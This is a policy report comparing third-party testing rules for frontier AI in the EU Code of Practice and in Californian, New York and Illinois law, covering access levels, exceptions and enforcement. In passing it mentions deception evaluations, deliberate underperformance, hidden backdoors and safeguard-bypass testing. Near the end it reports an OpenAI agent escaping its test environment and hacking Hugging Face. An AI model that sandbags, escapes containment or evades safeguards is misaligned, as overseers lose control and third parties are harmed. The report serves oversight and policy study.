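# Third-party testing in national and international standards for frontier AI

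## What third-party testing means and how to compare the rules

In third-party testing of frontier AI, the most capable AI models and the companies that build them are examined by people those companies do not control. Outside testing is useful because a company that reviews only its own work has a conflict of interest, and because outsiders bring methods and expertise that its staff may lack. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology's (CDT) survey of US proposals, gives both reasons but warns that it "remains notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

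Third-party testing entered policy through company pledges. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, with testing "carried out in part by independent experts", according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The pledges did not specify who the experts were, what they could see or what would happen if a company skipped the testing. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that an accompanying document limited the pledges to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded products already on sale. Companies included external evaluation again in their commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit.

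### Which models and companies the laws cover

Researchers tend to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Legislators have mostly preferred to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which they can count in advance. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. The European Commission can also designate a model based on other evidence of its capabilities or impact.

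The two states also set a revenue threshold. Their heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Suppose a company with revenue of $200 million trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it must publish a short transparency report covering details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to produce a safety framework (the document in which a developer sets out how it manages severe risks) or disclose whether outsiders tested the model. With revenue of $600 million, it would have to do both.

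Compute is a proxy for danger, as everyone involved seems to recognize. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A developer can estimate its compute before training begins but can get benchmark scores only afterwards. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, SB 53 requires it to weigh qualities including simplicity, early certainty about whether a definition applies, and whether someone besides the developer can verify the answer.

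Compute does poorly on that last quality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. It also estimated that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, the frontier moves from the European threshold to the American one in about twenty months, and a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. Recital 111 of the AI Act provides for this by calling for the threshold to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

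A developer may also reach frontier capabilities while staying below the compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. California and Illinois partly cover the first technique, since their totals include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Neither total includes the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions, though using more of it can improve results.

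### Four kinds of assessment

The phrase "third-party testing" commonly covers four jobs, and a company can do well in one while nobody has attempted the others.

A capability evaluator tries to find out what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In 2025, for instance, the security firm Irregular evaluated the cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo Research specialises in evaluating models for deception.

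Safeguard testing examines the barriers between those capabilities and a user: the model's learned refusals, and separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs are among the organisations that try to get past them. These tests need the safeguards exactly as customers will meet them, whereas capability tests need them switched off, because a refusal hides what the model can do.

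A security review looks at the company's defences against theft and tampering. Conventional security reviews are mature, and Brundage and colleagues note that some leading developers already engage outside auditors for SOC 2, a standard type of report on a service company's controls. Review is much less developed for problems specific to AI, such as protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Protecting the weights matters for the other jobs too, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.

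In a compliance audit, an auditor checks whether a developer has done what a law, or its own framework, requires. Unlike the other kinds of third-party testing, this need not involve the model. Illinois will require such an audit every year from 2028.

A developer could pass an audit under the Illinois act even if no outsider had tested its model. The act requires a published framework describing how the developer "approaches" the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The developer could meet this requirement by writing that its own staff test every model and that it brings in outside evaluators when it sees fit. The act also requires the transparency report to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the developer could truthfully report that none were. If everything else was in order, the auditor could certify compliance.

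Such an audit still has some value, because the auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. If the developer's framework included a promise of outside testing and none took place, the auditor should notice. But the strength of the check depends heavily on what the developer chose to promise. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, makes this complaint about the Californian law, arguing that a company could in effect declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The wording on frameworks is nearly identical in the two states, so the complaint also applies to Illinois, even though its law requires an annual audit.

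The opposite mistake is to treat a good model evaluation as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, where a finding is accurate about what was examined but misleading about the overall risk. For example, an evaluator may test the flagship product while the company uses a version with fewer safeguards internally, or test a model that later gains new tools and looser filters. Narrow scope may also have limited the effect of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

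### Levels of access

What an evaluator can find depends on the access the developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and the time allowed for the evaluation.

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator uses the public product like any customer. This testing can expose failures that ordinary users will encounter. It cannot show the model's full abilities because guardrails conceal them, and query limits may allow too few runs for reliable statistics. It also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

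Black-box access before release lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers. Its value depends heavily on which version of the model is supplied. If an ordinary model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or only refusing. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that produces refusals, removes much of that doubt, as does switching off the classifiers. Some evaluators also see the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, which can help to distinguish deliberate underperformance from real inability. Black-box testing gives no assurance about inputs nobody tried, and it has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

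Grey-box access gives an evaluator partial access to a model's internals. The evaluator may fine-tune the model on chosen data, to see whether a little training brings out a dormant ability, or read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is without sampling it, by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words or fragments, but only if they thought to check that answer.

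White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter the model's internal activity and retrain the model toward any objective. According to Charnock and colleagues, these methods can reveal dangerous capabilities that testing only inputs and outputs would miss. They also carry the greatest risk of leaking the developer's secrets, although a controlled interface can allow much of this work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even an evaluator who knows everything about a model cannot tell from that which versions the company is running or who may use them.

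To check whether a company published only its better results or overrode a warning, an outsider needs the company's internal records: test results, incident reports, logs of computing use, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. These records cannot show what the model would do in a test that nobody ran, and an outsider may struggle to confirm that they are complete. In the most limited form of access, the company gives only an assurance. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

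Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" based on access, time and method. An audit at the lowest level typically involves a few weeks' work on one system and may catch honest errors, but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Only the highest level is meant to rule out deception, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

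The labels for levels of access have no settled definitions. Charnock and colleagues class seeing a model's chain of thought as black-box access, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as grey-box. Saying that an evaluator had "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator could do.

### Statutes, codes, agreements and standards

A statute binds everyone who falls within its definitions, and a public authority can enforce it. SB 53, for example, creates civil penalties. A code of practice may instead describe one way to satisfy a statute. The AI Act places duties on providers (its word for developers) of the most capable models, and *Article 55* lets them rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard. This is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up to support EU law, and following it will create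 a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither the code nor the standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The European Commission calls its 2025 Code of Practice an "adequate voluntary tool" because providers can choose how to prove compliance, but a company that declines to sign must still meet the duties in the Act.

Voluntary agreements such as the 2023 pledges have no statutory force, and a company that breaks one mostly risks its reputation. Technical standards, such as ISO 27001 on managing information security, set out detailed requirements or methods. Following them is optional unless a law, contract or customer requires it.

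The categories overlap. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. Company policy therefore becomes legally binding, although the company may change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### Six questions for every rule

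The same six questions make these instruments comparable, whatever their legal form.

1. What triggers the duty? It may be a release, a date in the calendar or a serious incident. A duty that arises only on release misses a model that a company keeps for its own use.
2. Who qualifies as the outsider? Some rules accept a government institute and others require a private body. Conditions on money and competence matter as well: Illinois lets a developer pay its auditor but forbids either to hold a financial interest in the other.
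3. What access must the developer give? A right to "appropriate" or "reasonably necessary" access leaves much to negotiation.
4. What must the developer or the outsider report? The answer ranges from a sentence on whether evaluators took part to a signed account of methods, evidence and failings.
5. Who may read the report? The public, a regulator and the company's board may each receive a different version, with different redactions.
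6. What follows from a breach, or from a bad finding? A developer that publishes its report late has broken a rule and may face a fine. One whose model does alarmingly well in a test of weapons knowledge may have broken none. Section 22757.12 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and it leaves that decision with the developer.

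## The European Union's Code of Practice

In the European Union, the requirement to have outsiders test a model comes from a voluntary Code of Practice. The law behind the code is the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act gives providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" four main duties: to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the models secure. None of these duties explicitly requires an outside tester. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security.

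The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code and published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties into ten commitments, with measures and appendices on how to carry them out. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the resulting reports and can investigate. Companies do not need its approval to release a model. According to the chapter's opening page, adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

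The drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption it creates. Each additional model needs outside evaluators, and that field is still small.

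When the code took effect in August 2025, its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that non-signatories set out the gaps between their own measures and the code's, and warned that they might face more requests for information and access. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that by August 2026 the Office expected companies to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The code is therefore the standard even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory could still argue that thorough internal testing meets Article 55,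 but it would have to persuade the Commission, which can impose fines.

### Who must test the model

Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to their own staff. This duty applies to each systemic risk separately, because signatories must analyse each one separately. Samwald and colleagues list four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company that hires only biologists to test its model has therefore not met the duty for cyberattacks. The appendix sets no minimum number of evaluators, so one organisation with enough expertise could cover several risks.

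The duty to involve outside evaluators is part of the full risk assessment a signatory must complete before placing a model on the EU market. The signatory must reopen that assessment if later events undermine it, but can reuse the parts that still hold. Between full assessments, signatories also run lighter tests, such as automated ones at set points in training. These tests need not involve outsiders, so outsiders may never evaluate a model kept for internal use.

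An "independent external" evaluator is a person or organisation with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its associates, and free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. The definition does not exclude government institutes or forbid signatories from paying evaluators. A fee that makes up 3 per cent of an evaluator's income probably creates no dependence, and one that makes up 70 per cent probably does, but the chapter sets no threshold.

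To count as adequately qualified, an evaluator needs three things:

1. Significant expertise in the risk concerned, together with skill and experience in evaluating models.
2. Appropriate information security, both internally and in dealings with others.
3. An agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the work requires any.

Appendix 3.4, which covers all evaluation teams, gives examples of suitable expertise, including a PhD or recognised publications on the risk, having designed a widely used test for it, and three years' work in a relevant field. These are only indications, and the code does not provide for accreditation. The company picks its own evaluator and explains the choice to the AI Office afterwards.

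### What the company owes its evaluators

Appendix 3.5 gives outsiders the same entitlements as internal teams, which Appendix 3.4 sets out under four heads: access, information, time and other resources.

Evaluators' access must be "adequate" and include, "as appropriate", much of what the previous section called grey-box and white-box access. An evaluator may see the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter its output), its raw scores for possible next words, and its chain of thought. The evaluator may also receive the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. "As appropriate" gives the company some room to refuse, but less than the phrase might suggest, because the chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating the risk. A company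 that gave biosecurity evaluators only the public version of a model, refusals included, would struggle to show that this access was adequate.

The information that companies must give evaluators includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), relevant training data, test sets and the results of earlier evaluations. Here too, the amount depends on the risk and the evaluation method. Past results are particularly useful to outside evaluators who have only a few weeks, because they can then concentrate on what the company's staff missed.

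Evaluators must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues give "at least 20 business days", or four working weeks, as a suitable period for most risks and methods. With slightly less time, three weeks or under, evaluators can usually do little more than run existing tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. But the 20-day figure is an example, and a company could defend a shorter period for a familiar test. Testing also has to fit between the date the model is ready to test and a launch date that the company sets for commercial reasons.

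The remaining resources are computing power, staff and engineering help. The computing budget should allow long runs and repeats. Engineers should help find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The company may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

In return, evaluators take on the security and confidentiality duties that come with being qualified. Those with deep access may also face background checks, since Appendix 4.4 requires them for employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased model weights. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A company that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, and later scores would partly measure memorisation. One drawback of the rule is that these logs could help a company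 notice that an evaluator's account had been stolen.

Outside evaluators cannot veto a release. Signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. They must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced their decision.

### The exception for similar models

A signatory may skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Appendix 2 sets out a two-stage test for deciding whether a model qualifies.

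First, the company needs a safe reference model. The model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know the model well, which the chapter assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

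The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. On relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks", the new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous. It must include a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

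Suppose a new model does slightly worse than its predecessor on every relevant test of biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge, but much better on tests of hacking. The company may be able to skip outside testing for weapons risks, but it must still find an outside evaluator for cyberattacks.

A company will find it hard to claim this exception honestly for its most capable model yet, because such a model is usually meant to score higher than earlier ones. The exception fits cheaper, smaller or lightly revised models much better, and saves evaluators from repeating work of little value. Besides the test before release, it waives the access that outsiders would otherwise get after release. If the whole model qualifies, the company also need not publish a summary of its report.

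A company could stretch this exception in several ways. The reference model may never have been tested by an outside evaluator, since older models qualify without one and a newer model may have used the other exception. The definition also does not clearly stop an exempted model from serving as the reference for the next. If each of ten successive models scored one point higher than the one before, and the company dismissed each rise as minor, the last would score ten points above the original reference model without any outside evaluation. A benchmark on which the old model already scored close to 100 per cent could not show any improvement. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should rule out tests that easy, but the company chooses the benchmarks and runs them.

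### The exception for a failed search

The other exception covers a company that looks for a qualified evaluator but does not appoint one. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must treat the missing outside test as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must also explain in its report to the AI Office how it met these conditions.

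This exception could more easily make the rule ineffective, because it applies however capable the model is. A company has considerable influence over whether its search succeeds, since it sets the fee, dates and confidentiality terms and judges who is qualified. An evaluator who rejects the confidentiality terms may fail the third condition for qualification, so the company could record that it found no qualified evaluator. The chapter does not require the company to delay a launch until an evaluator is available, or limit how often the company can use the exception.

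The burden of using it is also uncertain. If a company's internal tests put a model just below the level at which it would need stronger protection against biological misuse, taking the lack of an outside test seriously might mean adding that protection anyway. But Samwald and colleagues don't specify how much wider the safety margin should be, and a company could add a paragraph on uncertainty and release the model as planned.

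Some companies will search properly and still find no evaluator, because few organisations combine knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons with experience of testing AI models and the security to handle an unreleased one. If the Code required external evaluation without exception, a shortage of evaluators would hold up releases. The AI Office can best guard against sham searches by asking for the public call for evaluators, the offers it drew and the company's replies. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions on risk and provide evidence of them on request. A company that repeatedly failed to find evaluators while its competitors succeeded would struggle to explain why.

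### The dispute over internal testing

During the drafting, industry representatives argued that the Act permits companies to rely on internal testing alone. Recital 114 helps their case because it calls for adversarial testing before release, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". On an ordinary reading of "or", thorough in-house testing satisfies the recital. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, still objected to external assessments as a burden after the third draft appeared in March 2025.

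The drafters kept the requirement. The final chapter cites the same recital as one of the legal grounds for its commitment on risk analysis, which includes the evaluations. Their position makes sense if "as appropriate" makes the choice of tester depend on the size of the risk, so that a company cannot simply prefer its own staff. In their published statement, the chairs defend the chapter more modestly as "a way of complying" with the Act and acknowledge "challenging legal constraints". A company that believes internal testing is enough can decline to sign and make its case to the Commission.

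That is a good defence of a voluntary code, but it does not settle what the Act requires. If industry's reading is right, the Commission cannot fine a company merely for not using an outside evaluator. It would have to show that the company's testing as a whole fell short of Article 55, and the lack of an outside evaluator would be only part of the evidence.

The final Code narrowed the requirement for external assessment. The third draft contained a separate commitment to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final text moved this duty to Appendix 3.5 and limited it to model evaluations. Under the draft wording, an outsider might also have examined the company's estimate of how likely an attack was, or its reasons for thinking a safeguard sufficient. The final text has the outside evaluator test the model and lets the company keep the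 rest of the analysis in-house.

### Outsiders after release

Measure 3.5 separately requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish criteria for applicants, which can be stricter for the version with the fewest safeguards than for the one on the market.

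These evaluators have some protections that the chapter does not spell out for those who work before release. The company may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing their findings by taking legal action or cutting off their access. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk or a similarly exceptional reason applies. There is no exception for a company that searches for evaluators and fails to find any.

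Giving external evaluators access after release helps find problems that earlier tests would miss, such as a way around the safeguards discovered months later. But the company still chooses which applicants get access, and the Code does not specify how many evaluators are "adequate". Because the findings come after release, they can lead to a fix or a withdrawal but cannot inform the decision to release the model.

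The code's requirements for the other kinds of outside assessment are weaker. Appendix 4.5 calls for independent security reviews where a company's "internal expertise is inadequate", but large developers will seldom admit that theirs is. The code does not require an annual compliance audit by an outsider. Instead, signatories review their own compliance with their safety frameworks at least once a year, and their boards or equivalent bodies must receive "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" about how the company manages risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret that commitment, gives companies a checklist for dividing up these responsibilities.

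### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The main document is the model report, which a signatory must give the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, so the Office has no guaranteed time to read it before release. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must give the reasons for release, including any influence that outside evaluators had. It need not include the evaluators' reports, so customers could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees them.

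Companies must submit the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. They may not redact their own results to protect commercial secrets. Outside evaluators' reports are a partial exception, because companies supply them only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. Evaluators may also tell the Office directly what access and resources they received. This is useful because a company has little reason to report that it gave an evaluator too little time, or a model whose refusals limited the testing.

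The public receives much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken safeguards.

| Subject | What the AI Office receives | What a published summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to systemic risk, the methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation | A high-level description of the risk assessment results |
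| Safeguards and security | All measures, with the limitations of the safeguards | A high-level description |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, the access they received and the reasons for choosing them | Nothing specific |
| No outside evaluator | A justification under one of the two exceptions | Nothing specific |
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of its approval | A summary, where one is necessary |

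The code does not require a company to say in its published summary whether an outsider tested the model, so readers may be unable to tell.

A company must update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as similarly safe. It must also update the report when something undermines its case for release, such as a serious incident or a new tool that extends what the model can do. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version.

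The confidentiality rules of Article 78 cover any information, including trade secrets, that authorities obtain under Article 55. Those rules bind the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act. They protect trade secrets and source code, public and national security, and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still exchange information with each other and issue warnings. Because Article 78 restricts the recipients of information, it does not stop a company from publishing its own model report in full.

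### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

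The timetable for these models did not change, although other parts of the Act were delayed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2027 and 2028, and adds that the amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

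Detailed rules for the Commission's own evaluations followed on 10 August. Article 92 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if a company's documents do not show whether the company has complied. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order access to the weights, the source code and the systems that host the model, up to the level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the testers' activity. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates, if it has made an initial finding that the company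 broke the Act.

These powers go well beyond those Appendix 3.5 gives an evaluator the company hires. The Commission can appoint outside experts to use them on its behalf, and it checks their independence more closely than the code does. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models.

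The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of the most advanced models. One subject was how much access companies give to outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know what companies do with safety recommendations from outside (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some leading developers received no request at that stage because they were already in close contact with the Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests. That total seems to include separate questions on copyright to more than 30 firms.

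Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests covering security, "external evaluation" and monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story that broke the news, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests were not findings that either company had broken the law.

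*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 staff. The chairs of the code had called for 100. A unit this small can read reports and ask for missing documents, but it would struggle to repeat the evaluations of every covered model, so it depends heavily on the outside evaluators the companies appoint.

The October requests also exposed a limit in the Act. They concerned incidents during testing, including one in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official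 replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, the Commission would act only after a model had escaped. Developers' duty under the code to appoint an outside evaluator would still begin when they prepare a model for release, and these models had caused harm before that point.

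## California, New York and Virginia

A signatory of the EU's code must normally find an outside evaluator for its most capable models or explain why it could not. California and New York only require large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators. As in Illinois, a developer can comply without using one, as long as it says so. Earlier drafts of both states' laws would have required companies to hire an independent auditor, but legislators removed this requirement from both. In 2026, California began considering who may work as an AI auditor, and Virginia began studying the same question.

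### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Whenever the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

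The act does not define "third party" or "evaluator", so a company could count a consultancy that earns nearly all its income from that company as a third party. The EU's code would probably exclude such a consultancy. The act also covers a narrower set of risks than the code. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. This definition omits large-scale manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's code, so a developer need not report whether outsiders tested for it.

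SB 53 also covers models that a company keeps for its own use, which the European duty to use outside evaluators does not. The act does not require outside evaluators, but large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries, because the act exempts them from public records law.

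New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with almost the same position as California's law, but took longer to get there. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

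DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a large developer's framework must cover how it uses third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks and safeguards, and that its transparency reports must state how far those third parties were involved. The two states' laws differ in one verb, with New York requiring a developer to describe how it "handles" each subject and California how it "approaches" each one. In *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, Gluck thinks this may make no practical difference, or may hint that New York expects a working practice and not just a policy. Gluck also notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test.

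| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if someone develops, deploys or operates them at least partly in New York |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million in the previous year | $500 million in the previous year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
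| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to make detailed rules | No broad power | Department of Financial Services |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None in the act |

The redaction rules are the same in both states. A developer may remove material from a published document if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions in advance. A developer would have good reason to remove the details of a test on biological weapons, but would struggle to justify hiding that an outsider ran it.

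Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, and only against large developers. The penalties are small compared with the EU's, where the maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would be $300 million.

The penalties also give companies a reason to promise little. If a company promised in its framework to allow three weeks of outside testing before every launch, but allowed only two, it would risk a fine of up to $1 million in California. If it had promised only to "consider" outside testing, it would risk almost nothing. A company might still make the firmer promise to reassure customers or investors.

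New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to narrow this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says that the department can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It might, for example, require developers to name their evaluators and state how long each had to test the model. It is less clear whether the power to implement a transparency law would allow the department to require audits. The department will have a dedicated office for this work, and large developers must pay for it.

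### The audit duties that legislators dropped

California first tried to make audits compulsory with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance. It would also have let the attorney general request unredacted copies of their records, which SB 53 does not. Newsom vetoed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, quotes his veto message at length. In the quoted passages, Newsom complains that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security", but he does not object to auditing.

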